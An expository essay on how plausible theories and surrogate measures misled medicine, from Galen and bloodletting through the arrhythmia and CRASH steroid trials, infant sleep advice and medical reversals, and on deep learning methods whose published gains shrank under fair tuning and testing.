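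Nobody could measure the balance of the humours, so a doctor had to judge it from the state of the patient. He could conclude that bleeding had restored the balance if the patient recovered, and that he had started too late or taken too little blood if the patient died. Both conclusions fitted the theory, and the second was a reason to bleed the next patient sooner and more heavily. Louis's figures on pneumonia were evidence against blaming delay, because the patients bled early had died more often than those bled late.

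Galen reasoned in a similar way about a drug. *Those who couldn't be cured* translates a passage in which he describes giving patients an earth from Armenia during a great plague. Everyone who drank it recovered quickly, he wrote, except those it did not help, who died. Nothing else helped them either, so he thought it clear that the drug "only failed to help those who couldn't be cured".

If the earth cured every curable patient, Galen would have seen some patients recover and the rest die. He would have seen the same if the earth did nothing and some patients recovered on their own, so his observation has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

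Galen also gave the earth for consumption, a wasting disease of the lungs. He expected it to stop the cough unless the patient seriously neglected his regimen or the air suddenly changed for the worse. Either might have caused a particular relapse, but Galen could choose an exception after he knew how the patient had fared, so a relapse never had to count against the drug.

### Empiricists and Rationalists

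Ancient doctors disagreed about whether treatment needed a theory. The Roman encyclopaedist Celsus set out both positions in the 1st century, and Jeremy Howick quotes him at length in the James Lind Library's *Aulus Cornelius Celsus and empirical and dogmatic medicine*.

The Rationalists, whom Celsus calls Dogmatics, held that a doctor must know the hidden cause of a disease to treat it properly. A disease caused by the humours would need a different treatment from one caused by particles stuck in invisible pores. They accepted that experience was necessary too, but thought that earlier doctors had worked out their remedies by reasoning and only then tried them. They also pointed out that new diseases sometimes appear that nobody has any experience with.

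The Empiricists replied that the endless disagreement about hidden causes showed that they could not be known. Doctors with incompatible theories, they said, had all restored patients to health, and farmers and ships' pilots learned by practice, not debate. Even when the cause was obvious, such as the blow that made a wound, a doctor could not work out the treatment from it. *On Ancient Medicine*, a work in the Hippocratic collection, similarly criticizes writers who traced all disease to one or two causes, such as heat or cold.

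The Empiricists were right that recoveries under rival theories could not prove any of them, but the same argument counts against their own method. If patients recover under doctors who treat them differently, their recovery is poor evidence for any of the treatments. The Empiricists believed that medicine began when people noticed that feverish patients who ate did worse than those who did not. This observation at least compared two groups, but the patients who ate had an appetite and the others did not, so their illnesses may have differed.

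Howick classes bloodletting as based on theory rather than observation. That seems too simple, because doctors believed they had seen it work. Al-Razi, a Persian physician who died in about 932, bled one group of patients who had what he took for early signs of meningitis, and deliberately left another group unbled. He reported that everyone in the unbled group developed meningitis, but he did not say how many patients he had or how he divided them. The Rationalists could therefore have defended bloodletting because of the humours, and the Empiricists because of the recoveries.

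### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Modern doctors know far more about the body than Galen did, and can measure much of what their theories describe. They often judge a treatment by a *stand-in measure*, something easy to measure that they use in place of the outcome that matters. Doctors call this a surrogate endpoint. Engineers similarly use test scores as stand-ins for how an AI system will behave. A treatment can improve the stand-in and still make the outcome worse.

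A heart attack often damages the heart's electrical system, and many survivors have extra heartbeats, in which the main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts the usual argument for treating these beats, that they could turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. Survivors with frequent extra beats were also more likely to die, even after researchers accounted for how well their hearts pumped. Doctors therefore expected suppressing the beats to save lives.

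Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed them well. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved both for life-threatening arrhythmias (abnormal heart rhythms) and for some milder ones that caused symptoms. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 people in the United States were taking the drugs by April 1989 (Maloney, 1989, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*). Nobody had shown that the drugs helped heart attack survivors live longer.

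The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute paid for a trial to find out. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* records that 27 centres began enrolling patients in June 1987 and planned to include 4,400. The patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Each first took encainide, flecainide or moricizine while a portable recorder counted the extra beats. By March 1989 the researchers had recruited 2,309 patients and, for 1,727 of them (75%), found a drug that suppressed the beats. They randomly assigned only these patients to the active drug or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which. This design favoured the theory, since everyone in the comparison had already responded to a drug.

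On 11 April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the deaths so far. The *Preliminary report* (1989) gives 56 deaths among 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, and 22 among 725 taking the placebo. The researchers stopped both drugs that month. The final count for this part of the trial covered 1,498 patients, whom the researchers had followed for ten months on average:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
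|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs more than doubled the death rate, and most of the extra deaths came from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. If the drugs had no effect on arrhythmia deaths, a gap this large would occur by chance about four times in 10,000. These figures are not enough to calculate a national death toll, because many of the 200,000 people were taking the drugs for other rhythm problems.

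Doctors could hardly have noticed this in their own practice, because the drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients over ten months, among people who were already at risk of sudden death. Watching for side effects would not have helped much, since fainting, heart failure and other non-fatal problems were about equally common in both groups.

Comparisons without random assignment could also have misled doctors. *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) reports that only 3.9% of the placebo patients died within a year, a lower rate than in earlier studies of heart attack survivors. A doctor who knew only the older rates might have thought 8% was normal. Patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress also had about 40% fewer arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests than those whose beats were hard to suppress. Fewer patients in the first group had previously had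 heart failure, so an easily suppressed arrhythmia was probably a sign of a healthier heart, but the difference looks like a benefit of suppression.

### Why the stand-in measure failed

A drug's effect on deaths has two parts:

effect on deaths = effect through the stand-in + effect by other routes

Extra beats predicted death but may not have caused it. A badly scarred heart could produce both the extra beats and the fatal rhythm, in which case removing the beats would save nobody. Even if the beats did cause some deaths, the drugs could cause more in another way. The 4.8-point rise in the death rate that the trial found could, for example, combine a 1-point fall from suppressing the beats with a 5.8-point rise from the drugs' other effects. The trial therefore shows that suppressing extra beats with these drugs did more harm than good, but not that the beats are harmless.

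Doctors already knew that drugs of this kind sometimes provoke dangerous rhythms. Maloney suggested that they might make fibrillation more likely when the heart muscle runs short of blood. The trial's researchers wrote that the cause of the extra deaths was unknown. They kept testing moricizine, whose early results had shown no clear harm. In a later stage of the trial, 17 of 665 patients died or had a cardiac arrest in their first two weeks on moricizine, compared with 3 of 660 who took a placebo or nothing. The researchers stopped that stage too, in August 1991.

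A stand-in measure can also hide a benefit. Beta blockers, another group of heart drugs, helped heart attack survivors with arrhythmias live longer, apparently for reasons unrelated to the extra beats. A doctor who judged drugs by the extra beats on a heart recorder might have preferred flecainide.

Similarly, *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* cites the false prediction that oestrogen would reduce deaths from heart disease by lowering the level of fats in the blood.

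### Laying babies on their fronts

Until the mid-1950s, books on infant care generally recommended that babies sleep on their backs or sides. Benjamin Spock's *Baby and Child Care* recommended the back in 1955 and the front in 1956. Spock explained in 1958 that a baby on his back was more likely to choke if he vomited, and might flatten one side of his head by always turning it the same way. Other authors repeated this advice, and some added that babies on their fronts had less wind or breathed more easily. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) traced the advice through 83 books and pamphlets and compared it with what researchers knew at the time.

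An earlier warning came in 1944, when Abramson, a pathologist in New York State, noticed that two thirds of babies who had apparently suffocated were lying face down, although most babies at the time slept in other positions. Health officials began a campaign against front sleeping. The next year a paediatrician named Woolley covered babies' faces with layers of blankets. The oxygen in the air they breathed fell only when he used a rubber sheet, and the babies moved if something obstructed their breathing. He rejected the suffocation theory, and the campaign soon ended. But Woolley had tested only one explanation, and babies could still have died more often on their fronts for some other reason.

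By 1970 two studies had compared the sleeping positions of living babies with those of babies who had died of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the sudden, unexplained death of a baby. Gilbert and colleagues combined their results and found that the odds of sleeping on the front rather than the back were 2.93 times as high among the babies who died. Because SIDS is rare, this is roughly three times the risk. The 95% confidence interval, which shows the uncertainty due to chance, ran from 1.15 to 7.47.

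This was not proof, because the interval only just excludes an odds ratio of 1, which would mean no difference, and a comparison of front sleeping with all other positions combined was not statistically significant until 1986. But nobody had good evidence for front sleeping, and turning a baby over is easy. By 1970 there was enough evidence to stop recommending front sleeping, and certainly enough to justify more studies.

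Instead, no study of the question appeared between 1970 and 1986, although several researchers had collected data. One of them, Bergman, found that 85% of the SIDS babies in a large American study had been on their fronts. He said the proportion was about the same among other babies, but gave no figures for them. Books stopped favouring the front after 1988 but did not consistently recommend the back until 1995.

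The advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts made the danger of doing so harder to detect. Families at low risk of SIDS were more likely to follow health advice, so the babies who slept on their fronts tended to be safer for other reasons. In studies from before the advice changed, the odds ratio for SIDS in front sleepers compared with back sleepers was 2.95. In later studies, after low-risk families had switched to the back, it was 6.91. Gilbert and colleagues call this the "healthy adopter" effect. They add that parents of babies who died may have misreported the sleeping position once they knew front sleeping was dangerous.

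Parents who followed the advice usually saw it succeed. Babies who sleep on their fronts sleep longer and have rounder heads. They probably sleep longer because they wake less easily and control their breathing and heartbeat less well, which may also be why some of them died. Spock was wrong to fear choking. According to the review *Sudden Infant Death Syndrome*, back sleeping does not increase choking, even in babies with reflux.

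After national campaigns against front sleeping, SIDS fell by 50–70% in many countries. The drop was quick, it followed the change in advice in one country after another, and the earlier studies had predicted it. This makes it stronger evidence than the before-and-after figures that misled doctors about pneumonia. Lullaby Trust's *Sleeping Position* (2026) notes that before the campaigns, SIDS rates had stayed fairly level while other causes of infant death declined.

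Gilbert and colleagues estimate that the advice caused 11,000 deaths in England and Wales from 1974 to 1991, and at least 50,000 in the United States, Australasia and the rest of Europe. They call the figure for England and Wales crude. They assume that without the advice, the SIDS rate would have stayed at 0.6 per 1,000 births, the rate in the year after the campaign. Anything else that lowered the rate at the same time would make the estimate too high.

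### Whether a causal claim needs a mechanism

In 1979 a Canadian task force ranked the evidence for treatments, with randomized trials at the top and expert opinion at the bottom. Rankings like this became central to evidence-based medicine, a movement to get doctors to rely on systematic comparisons of patients' outcomes. Greenhalgh (2026) complains in *Adding a ‘+’ to ‘EBM’ Is Insufficient and Misleading* that some followers then ignored evidence about mechanisms, or how treatments act on the body.

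The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that to establish a causal claim, researchers must show both that the supposed cause and effect are correlated and that a mechanism connects them. *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* explains that correlation alone is not enough because it may also come from confounding, reverse causation, biased selection or chance. Evidence of a mechanism makes these other explanations less likely.

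Howick objects that doctors have often known that a treatment worked long before they knew how. They knew that fruit prevented scurvy and that sleeping on their backs protected babies before there was an accepted explanation for either. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors in Vienna wash their hands, and deaths from childbed fever fell sharply. On Russo and Williamson's view, he did not know that handwashing had prevented the deaths, because he had no acceptable mechanism. Using their thesis to decide when to act would have led to more deaths. The thesis is easier to defend as a rule about when scientists should consider a question settled, because Semmelweis could have had good reason to insist on handwashing before anyone was sure why it worked.

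Both sides cite the arrhythmia trial. Howick says it shows trials correcting a false belief about mechanisms. The philosopher Bennett Holman blames the drug companies' influence and denies that the case favours statistics over mechanisms, according to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* He has some support from Maloney, who wrote in 1989 that advertisements in medical journals had played down the drugs' tendency to cause arrhythmias. Doctors who considered everything known about the mechanism would have had reason to worry.

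The case doesn't refute Russo and Williamson either, because they require a correlation as well as a mechanism, and before the trial nobody had shown that patients on the drugs lived longer. The trial's result is harder for them to explain, since doctors accepted that the drugs killed patients without knowing exactly how. They could reply that the drugs' known tendency to cause arrhythmias was enough evidence of a mechanism. But then their thesis would require much less than a full explanation, and it would be fairly close to what Howick accepts.

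Greenhalgh, who works with Williamson on a research project, goes further and argues that researchers need to know something about mechanisms even to design a trial. Folic acid prevents defects of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. The tube closes by about the 28th day of pregnancy, often before a woman knows she is pregnant, so the researchers who tested folic acid had women start taking it before conception. If they had waited until the first antenatal visit, they would have found no benefit however many women they enrolled. She admits, though, that nobody has a good method for deciding between two plausible mechanisms, which is the difficulty Howick's examples show.

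### What a correct theory adds

A trial shows a treatment's average effect on the patients in it. A doctor who expects the same result in other patients needs a reason to think that the differences between the two groups do not matter. *Causal Evidence and Dispositions in Medicine and Public Health* describes a similar argument by Angus Deaton and Nancy Cartwright that trial results are useful only when combined with other evidence about causes.

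The flecainide trial included only heart attack survivors, but doctors later avoided the drug in patients with many other kinds of heart damage. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* calls this a major error of interpretation. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* describes a comparison of 236 patients who took flecainide for rhythm problems that begin above the heart's main pumping chambers with 154 patients from an arrhythmia clinic. Survival over six years was similar, which is mildly reassuring, but the groups were small and not randomized. If researchers knew why flecainide killed heart attack survivors, they could check whether patients with other heart damage faced the same danger.

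Doctors know how tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug, works. It acts on the oestrogen receptor, which some tumours lack. Suppose that it cuts relapses by 40% in patients whose tumours have the receptor and does nothing for the rest, and that both groups would otherwise relapse equally often. In a trial where 75% of patients have the receptor, the average reduction is 0.75 × 40% = 30%. In a clinic where only 25% have it, the reduction is 10%. A doctor who knew only the trial's average would expect 30% in the clinic too. Knowing about the receptor lets doctors test each tumour and predict who will benefit.

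The Rationalists wanted theory to guide them in treating diseases that nobody had seen before. Humoral theory gave doctors confident answers about new diseases, but they could fit almost any result to it afterwards. The theory that tamoxifen works by blocking the oestrogen receptor is easier to test. It implies that the drug should do nothing for tumours without the receptor, and a trial in patients with those tumours could prove it wrong.

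## What a controlled trial adds, and how often established practice fails one

For more than 30 years doctors gave corticosteroids, drugs that reduce swelling, to people with serious head injuries. The theory was plausible, because a swollen brain presses against the skull and 80% of people who die of head injuries show signs of raised pressure. In 1961 two doctors reported that the drugs had quickly helped 28 of 34 patients whose brains were swollen from tumours or surgery. *Italian guidelines on the assessment and management of pediatric head injury* mentions two trials from the 1970s that also favoured the drugs for head injuries. But in *Corticosteroids in acute traumatic brain injury*, Alderson and Roberts (1997) combined the deaths from 13 randomized trials and could not tell whether the drugs raised or lowered the risk of death. Just under half of the British intensive care units in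 a recent survey were using them.

A much larger trial, called CRASH, began in 1999. *The CRASH trial protocol* (CRASH trial management group, 2001) describes a design that guards against most of the errors that misled doctors about older treatments.

### The parts of a randomized trial

A trial needs a comparison group because many patients recover anyway. In CRASH, 82% of the patients who received a placebo were alive two weeks later.

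The two groups also have to be alike. Louis's early and late groups differed in age because nobody had assigned patients to them. In CRASH, a computer assigned patients at random. Each emergency department kept numbered packs, some containing the steroid methylprednisolone and others a placebo. The doctor phoned in, answered a few questions about the patient and learned which pack to use. Apart from chance differences, random allocation balances the groups even on things nobody records. Statisticians can calculate how large those differences are likely to be. With about 5,000 patients in each group, they were small. The median age was 33 in one group and 32 in the other, and 39.4% of each had a severe injury.

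Doctors must not know the next assignment when they decide whether to enrol a patient. If patients received the drug and the placebo alternately, a doctor who hoped the drug would succeed could hold back the frailest patients until a placebo was next. CRASH prevented this by naming the pack only after the patient had entered the trial. Across the 13 earlier trials, the odds of death were 9% lower with steroids. When Alderson and Roberts kept only the trials that had best concealed the assignments, the odds were 4% higher. They thought poor concealment might explain the change, but it could also have been chance.

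Blinding means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment, so that expectation and politeness affect both groups' reports equally. Doctors who know may also give the groups different care, or judge a doubtful result in the treatment's favour. Blinding matters more for pain than for deaths, which are hard to misjudge.

Researchers should also name the main outcome before they see any results. Suppose they measure 20 unrelated outcomes of a useless drug and test each at the usual 5% level, which means accepting a 5% risk of mistaking chance for an effect. The probability that at least one outcome will appear to change is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The CRASH group chose as its main outcomes death within two weeks, and death or dependence on others at six months. It also said in advance that it would compare patients by injury severity and time since injury.

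Finally, researchers have to trace everyone and count each patient in the group they were assigned to, as they did in the Camden trial. They also have to follow patients for long enough to see how they fare. One of the earlier steroid trials had an unusually favourable result, but it recorded the outcome when patients left hospital, and 19% of them were then "unconscious stabilised". Alderson and Roberts suspected that the short follow-up explained the result.

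### A sham operation for angina

Surgeons in the 1950s had an operation for angina, the chest pain caused by too little blood reaching the heart muscle. They tied off the two internal mammary arteries, which run down the inside of the chest wall. Small branches connect these arteries to those of the heart, so blocking the mammary arteries below the branches was meant to send more blood to the heart. The operation required only a small cut and a local anaesthetic. *Placebo in Surgical Research* calls it the most popular treatment for angina at the end of the decade.

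The early results were good in two series, but neither had a comparison group. *The Human Coronary Collateral Circulation, Its Extracardiac Anastomoses and Their Therapeutic Promotion* describes one, in which an Italian team reported consistent improvement among 304 patients, lasting up to four years. In the other, 68% of 50 patients had relief.

*An Evaluation of Internal-Mammary-Artery Ligation by a Double-Blind Technic* (Cobb, Thomas and colleagues, 1959) compared the operation with a sham version in 17 patients. Counts are available for 15 of them. Five of the eight who had the real operation felt relief, as did five of the seven who had the sham. The doctors did not tell the patients they were in a controlled trial, which would be unacceptable today.

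Dimond, Kittle and Crockett (1960), in *Comparison of Internal Mammary Artery Ligation and Sham Operation for Angina Pectoris*, reported a similar trial with 18 patients. The surgeon chose five at random for a sham operation, in which he cut the skin and exposed the arteries but did not tie them. Neither the patients nor the cardiologists who examined them knew which operation each patient had had. All five sham patients rated themselves at least 50% better, compared with nine of the 13 whose arteries were tied. One of the five, who had been taking 15 nitroglycerin tablets a day for his pain, took perhaps one a week after the sham and believed that he was cured. Another told his doctor that he "could feel the difference the moment the arteries were tied off".

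The patients also exercised until they felt pain, while a machine recorded their hearts' electrical activity. Fifteen of the 18 had lasting relief, but 13 of those 15 still had abnormal recordings after about as much exercise as before. One sham patient said at his six-week visit that he felt much better, and died suddenly the next day.

In these trials, the groups differed only in whether the surgeon tied the arteries, and the patients whose arteries he left alone did just as well. The relief reported by earlier patients was therefore very weak evidence for tying them. The trials cannot show how much of the relief came from expectation, because every patient had an operation.

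*The Human Coronary Collateral Circulation* argues that the trials were too small to show that the operation didn't work. Across the two trials, 14 of 21 patients improved after the real operation and 10 of 12 after the sham, and with so few patients, chance could hide a moderate benefit. The review attributes the end of the practice more to the arrival of bypass surgery than to the sham trials. Researchers have since revived the idea by blocking the artery on the right side with a small device in 50 patients, and measured better blood flow to the heart six weeks later. That study had no sham group, so they planned a sham-controlled trial in 250 patients to test whether the device lets people exercise for longer.

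### Why doctors did not notice the harm from steroids

The CRASH researchers planned to enrol 20,000 patients, enough to detect a fall of two percentage points in the death rate. In May 2004, when they had enrolled 10,008, the monitoring committee showed the results to the trial's leaders, who stopped recruitment. *Effect of intravenous corticosteroids on death within 14 days in 10008 adults* (2004) reports that 1,052 patients on the steroid died within two weeks (21.1%), compared with 893 on the placebo (17.9%). If the drug made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 10,000 trials.

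The drug caused about one extra death for every 31 patients. In their protocol, the researchers had imagined that treating 500,000 people would prevent 10,000 deaths. At the rates they found, treating that many people would have caused 16,000 deaths.

The extra deaths were too few for a doctor to notice in one hospital. According to *Recent advances in traumatic brain injury*, 239 hospitals took part, so each enrolled 42 patients on average. Among 42 patients like these, we would expect about nine deaths with the steroid and seven or eight without it. Chance alone often changes such a count by two or three.

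Comparing hospitals that used steroids with hospitals that did not would have been little better. *Between-centre differences and treatment effects in randomized controlled trials* analysed the CRASH data and found that the odds of death ranged from 0.27 times the average in the safest hospitals to 3.71 times in the deadliest. If the average hospital had the trial's overall death rate of 19.5%, death rates would range from about 6% to 47%. The steroid multiplied the odds of death by only 1.23. Adjusting for age, injury severity and the pupils' reaction to light widened the differences between hospitals, so something else about the hospitals or their patients must have mattered a great deal.

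How many patients does it take to detect the drug's effect? If p₁ and p₂ are the death rates in two equal groups, the number needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. With rates of 0.211 and 0.179, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.313 / 0.00102, or about 2,400 patients in each group. The table shows the chance of detecting the same gap in comparisons of other sizes.

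| Patients, divided equally between drug and placebo | Chance of detecting the harm |
|---|---|
| 42 (the average hospital in CRASH) | 4% |
| 2,073 (all the earlier trials combined) | 45% |
| 4,800 | 80% |
| 10,008 (CRASH) | 98% |

The steroid group still had more deaths at six months. *Final results of MRC CRASH, a randomised placebo-controlled trial of intravenous corticosteroid* covers 9,673 of the patients at that point, when 25.7% of the steroid group and 22.3% of the placebo group had died, a gap of 173 deaths. Missing patients are unlikely to explain the gap. By the published percentages, about 180 of them had been on the placebo, and to close the gap nearly all of those would have had to die while everyone missing from the steroid group survived. The evidence on disability is weaker. In the steroid group 38.1% were dead or severely disabled, compared with 36.3% in the placebo group,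 a difference that could be due to chance.

Nobody knows why the steroid killed patients. The Bottom Line's *CRASH 1* notes that the researchers did not investigate causes of death. Steroids raise blood sugar, so some doctors may have guessed who was taking the drug and treated those patients differently. The researchers also chose a much higher dose than earlier trials had used, because large doses had protected injured nerve tissue in animals. We therefore cannot tell from CRASH how many patients died from the lower doses that other doctors had given.

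### How often established practices fail

A *medical reversal* occurs when a randomized trial finds that an established practice is no better than what it replaced or than doing less. Examples are CRASH and the trial that stopped the heart-rhythm drugs encainide and flecainide. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) searched for reversals in *JAMA* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017. It found 3,017 trials of medical practices, of which 1,373 tested something new. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021) searched three leading cancer journals from 2009 to 2018.

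| | General journals | Cancer journals |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trials | 3,017 | 1,542 |
| Trials of established practices | 1,644 | 495 |
| Reversals | 396 | 64 |
| Reversals as a share of all trials | 13% | 4% |
| Reversals as a share of trials of established practices | 24% | 13% |

Both papers give reversals as a percentage of all trials, including trials of new treatments, which could not have produced a reversal. The last row is a better guide to how often an established practice fails when tested. In an earlier count, Vinay Prasad and colleagues (2013) found 146 reversals published between 2001 and 2010. The cancer treatments had been in use for a median of at least nine years before the trials that refuted them, and one had been in use for 50.

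Researchers run trials where there is doubt, so these results do not show that a quarter of medicine is useless. Doctors could enroll a patient in CRASH only if they were substantially uncertain whether to give steroids. Nobody randomly withholds treatment from people with severe bleeding to test whether stopping the bleeding helps.

We cannot infer the share of established practices that are useless from the failure rate in trials unless we know how researchers chose what to test. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 practices are useless, and that researchers test 50 of those and 150 of the others. If every trial gives the right answer, 25% of the tested practices will fail, although only 10% of all practices are useless. If instead 400 of the 1,000 are useless, and researchers test 80 of those and 240 of the others, the failure rate is again 25%, although 40% of all practices are useless.

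Money affects that choice, because a company has little to gain from testing a product that already sells. Industry alone paid for 9% of the reversal trials in the general journals, though it funded between 35% and 49% of the trials in a large American register. Editors may favour trials that overturn common practice, which would raise the reported failure rate. But Haslam and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of negative trials are never published, so some reversals are probably missing.

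A failed trial also doesn't prove that a practice is useless, let alone harmful. Herrera-Perez and colleagues count yearly mammograms for women in their forties as a reversal, based on a British trial. Deaths from breast cancer were 17% lower among the women assigned to screening, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 34% lower to 4% higher. That result is consistent with a substantial benefit and also with none. Another reversal rests on a trial in which 16 older people took the sleeping pill zopiclone and 12 took a placebo. Even a trial with 80% power will miss a real effect of the expected size one time in five.

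Herrera-Perez and colleagues also looked for other evidence, and dropped 19 possible reversals because a systematic review contradicted them. Reviews confirmed 209 of the remaining 396, and those 209 make up 13% of the trials of established practices. For the rest, reviews were inconclusive or did not exist. The 396 are trials rather than separate practices, and two of them tested the same technique, bypass surgery on a beating heart. The team counted a practice as established if guidelines recommended it or doctors demonstrably used it outside trials, so it did not have to be common.

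Some of the reversals, however, concern very common treatments. According to one estimate, surgeons in the United States trim torn knee cartilage in more than 465,000 patients a year. In a trial of patients who also had arthritis, those who had the operation could move about no better after six months than those who began with physical therapy. Stroke patients wore long compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs. Clots were about as common with the stockings (10%) as without them (10.5%), but 5% of those who wore them had complications such as skin damage, compared with 1% of the others.

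### What happens after a practice fails

Herrera-Perez and colleagues write that doctors give up a refuted practice "slowly and with resistance". A year after the first CRASH results, Alderson and Roberts concluded in *Corticosteroids for acute traumatic brain injury* (2005) that doctors should no longer routinely use steroids for head injury. *Variation in general supportive and preventive intensive care management* (2018) reports a survey of 66 hospitals in a European brain injury project. Eight (12%) still gave steroids to treat the injury itself: five "rarely", two "sometimes" and one "frequently".

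That is far below the British figure of nearly half from the 1990s, but the two surveys covered different hospitals, and neither shows when hospitals stopped giving steroids. The decline can't all be credited to CRASH, because the Brain Trauma Foundation had already advised against steroids before the trial began. Their use was more common in poorer countries, where 4 of 11 hospitals still gave them for brain injury, compared with 4 of 55 in richer ones.

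## Deep learning methods whose gains shrank under fair comparison

The CRASH researchers needed five years and 10,008 patients to find that steroids increased deaths among people with head injuries. A deep learning engineer can often run a controlled comparison in days by training one network with a new method and another without it. The results aren't distorted by patients who recover on their own or by doctors choosing whom to treat. Even so, many published methods lost some or all of their advantage when researchers compared them fairly with older ones.

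### How a method earns its score

To test an idea for a method, an engineer first trains a network with it. Training starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in random order, so two runs of the same method end with slightly different scores. The engineer then *tunes* the method, searching for the settings, such as the learning rate, that make it perform best. This involves training the network with various settings and comparing the results on a validation set of examples that the network did not train on.

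The engineer then runs a final test of the best version on fresh examples, which should not have influenced any earlier choice. If the new system differs from the old one in several ways, the engineer can also perform an *ablation*, removing one component to see whether performance changes. The published paper lists the new method's score in a table next to the baselines' scores.

A useless method can gain an advantage at every step:

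| Step | How a useless method can come out ahead |
|---|---|
| Training | The engineer reports one lucky run, or gives the new method a larger network or more computing power |
| Tuning | The engineer tries many settings for the new method and few for the baseline |
| Final test | The engineer looks at the test score repeatedly and keeps the best version, or the training data contain the test questions |
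| Ablation | Nobody removes the components one at a time, so a useless one shares the credit |
| Publication | Researchers who tried the method without success do not report it |

Readers often cannot check for these problems. *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?* (Király, Mateen and Sonabend, 2018) reviewed 121 papers that presented new prediction methods at the 2017 conference where Rahimi gave his speech. Only 55% compared the new method with the best existing one. Confidence intervals appeared in 32%, but no paper explained how they were calculated, and just 3% compared methods formally, for example with a significance test. The review covered one type of method at one conference. A paper can fail these checks and still describe a good method, but readers will not know how much of the method's lead over others came from chance.

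### Unequal tuning

Suppose two methods are equally good. Each method's scores vary from one setting to another and are normally distributed, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The inventor of the new method tries 50 settings for it and two for the baseline, and reports the best score for each.

| Settings tried | Expected best, in standard deviations above average | Expected best score |
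|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 70.28 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 70.77 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 71.12 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 71.25 |

The new method is no better, but on average it will lead by (2.25 − 0.56) × 0.5 = 0.84 points. Each of the 52 settings is equally likely to produce the highest score, and 50 of them belong to the new method, so it will win with a probability of 50/52, or 96%. Even if a method that works always won, the likelihood ratio of a win would be only 1/0.96 = 1.04. This is weaker evidence than a single recovery gave for the imaginary drug that raised the recovery rate from 80% to 90%. If the inventor had tried 26 settings for each method, a useless new method would have won only half the time.

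The 0.84-point lead may not survive a second test. If the scores vary only because of luck in training, retraining both systems will erase the lead. If some settings are better than others, the new system will stay ahead as long as the baseline keeps its poor settings. Its users will get a real benefit, but they could have had it by tuning the old method. This case is harder to detect because the result repeats. Tuning is then a confounder, as severity of illness can be in medicine.

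*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes a series of published improvements in language modelling that researchers had credited to complex new architectures. When Melis and colleagues tuned the new networks and an older type, the LSTM, equally well, the LSTMs performed best, though they had hardly changed since 1997. The published gains had come from better tuning, not from the new architectures. Lipton and Steinhardt think other researchers would have learned more from the details of the tuning, but reviewers tend to reward technical novelty.

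They also complain that researchers often propose several changes at once without a proper ablation, when only one of the changes may be responsible for the improvement. But an ablation can also mislead when two components do the same job. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so an engineer may conclude that both are useless, even though removing both would do real damage.

### Repeated tests, leaked questions and faulty measures

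Two equally good and equally tuned systems can still differ by luck in the final test. If a system is right on a share p of all possible questions, its score on n randomly chosen questions will typically miss p by about

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a system that is right 80% of the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 1.3 percentage points on a test of 1,000 questions and 7.3 points on a test of 30.

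An engineer who repeatedly checks the test score and reports the best result turns this luck into a bias. Suppose the engineer builds 20 versions of a system, each right 80% of the time, tries them all on the same 1,000 questions, and reports the best score. If the versions make independent mistakes, the best will score about 82.4% on average. Similar systems tend to fail on the same questions, which makes the bias smaller. Testing the chosen version on a new set of questions would remove it.

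Language models learn from huge collections of text, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a 500-question benchmark and has also memorized the answers to 100 of the questions. It will get 100 + 0.6 × 400 = 340 right, or 68%. If the baseline is an older model that can also solve 60% but whose training text predates the benchmark, any new method in the newer model will seem to add 8 points. If both models had memorized the same questions, both scores would be too high, but the comparison would be nearly fair.

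Benchmark questions can also be flawed. Lipton and Steinhardt mention a study of a benchmark meant to test how well systems understand news articles. A single sentence was enough to answer 73% of the questions, and only 2% required several sentences. The remaining 25% were ambiguous or contained errors. Simple networks also did better on the benchmark than the complicated ones other researchers had tried. Even with fair tuning, a high score was poor evidence that a system could follow a whole article.

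### Finding similar images

*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found most of these problems in one field, metric learning. Metric learning trains a network to turn each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. An image search program can use these lists to find pictures that resemble the one a user submits.

The contrastive loss and the triplet loss are two classic training methods from 2006. The contrastive loss penalizes the network if it places two images of the same class too far apart or two images of different classes too close together. The triplet loss penalizes the network unless it places each image closer, by a set margin, to an image of the same class than to one of another class. Many later papers reported relative gains of more than 100% over the contrastive loss and nearly 50% over the triplet loss.

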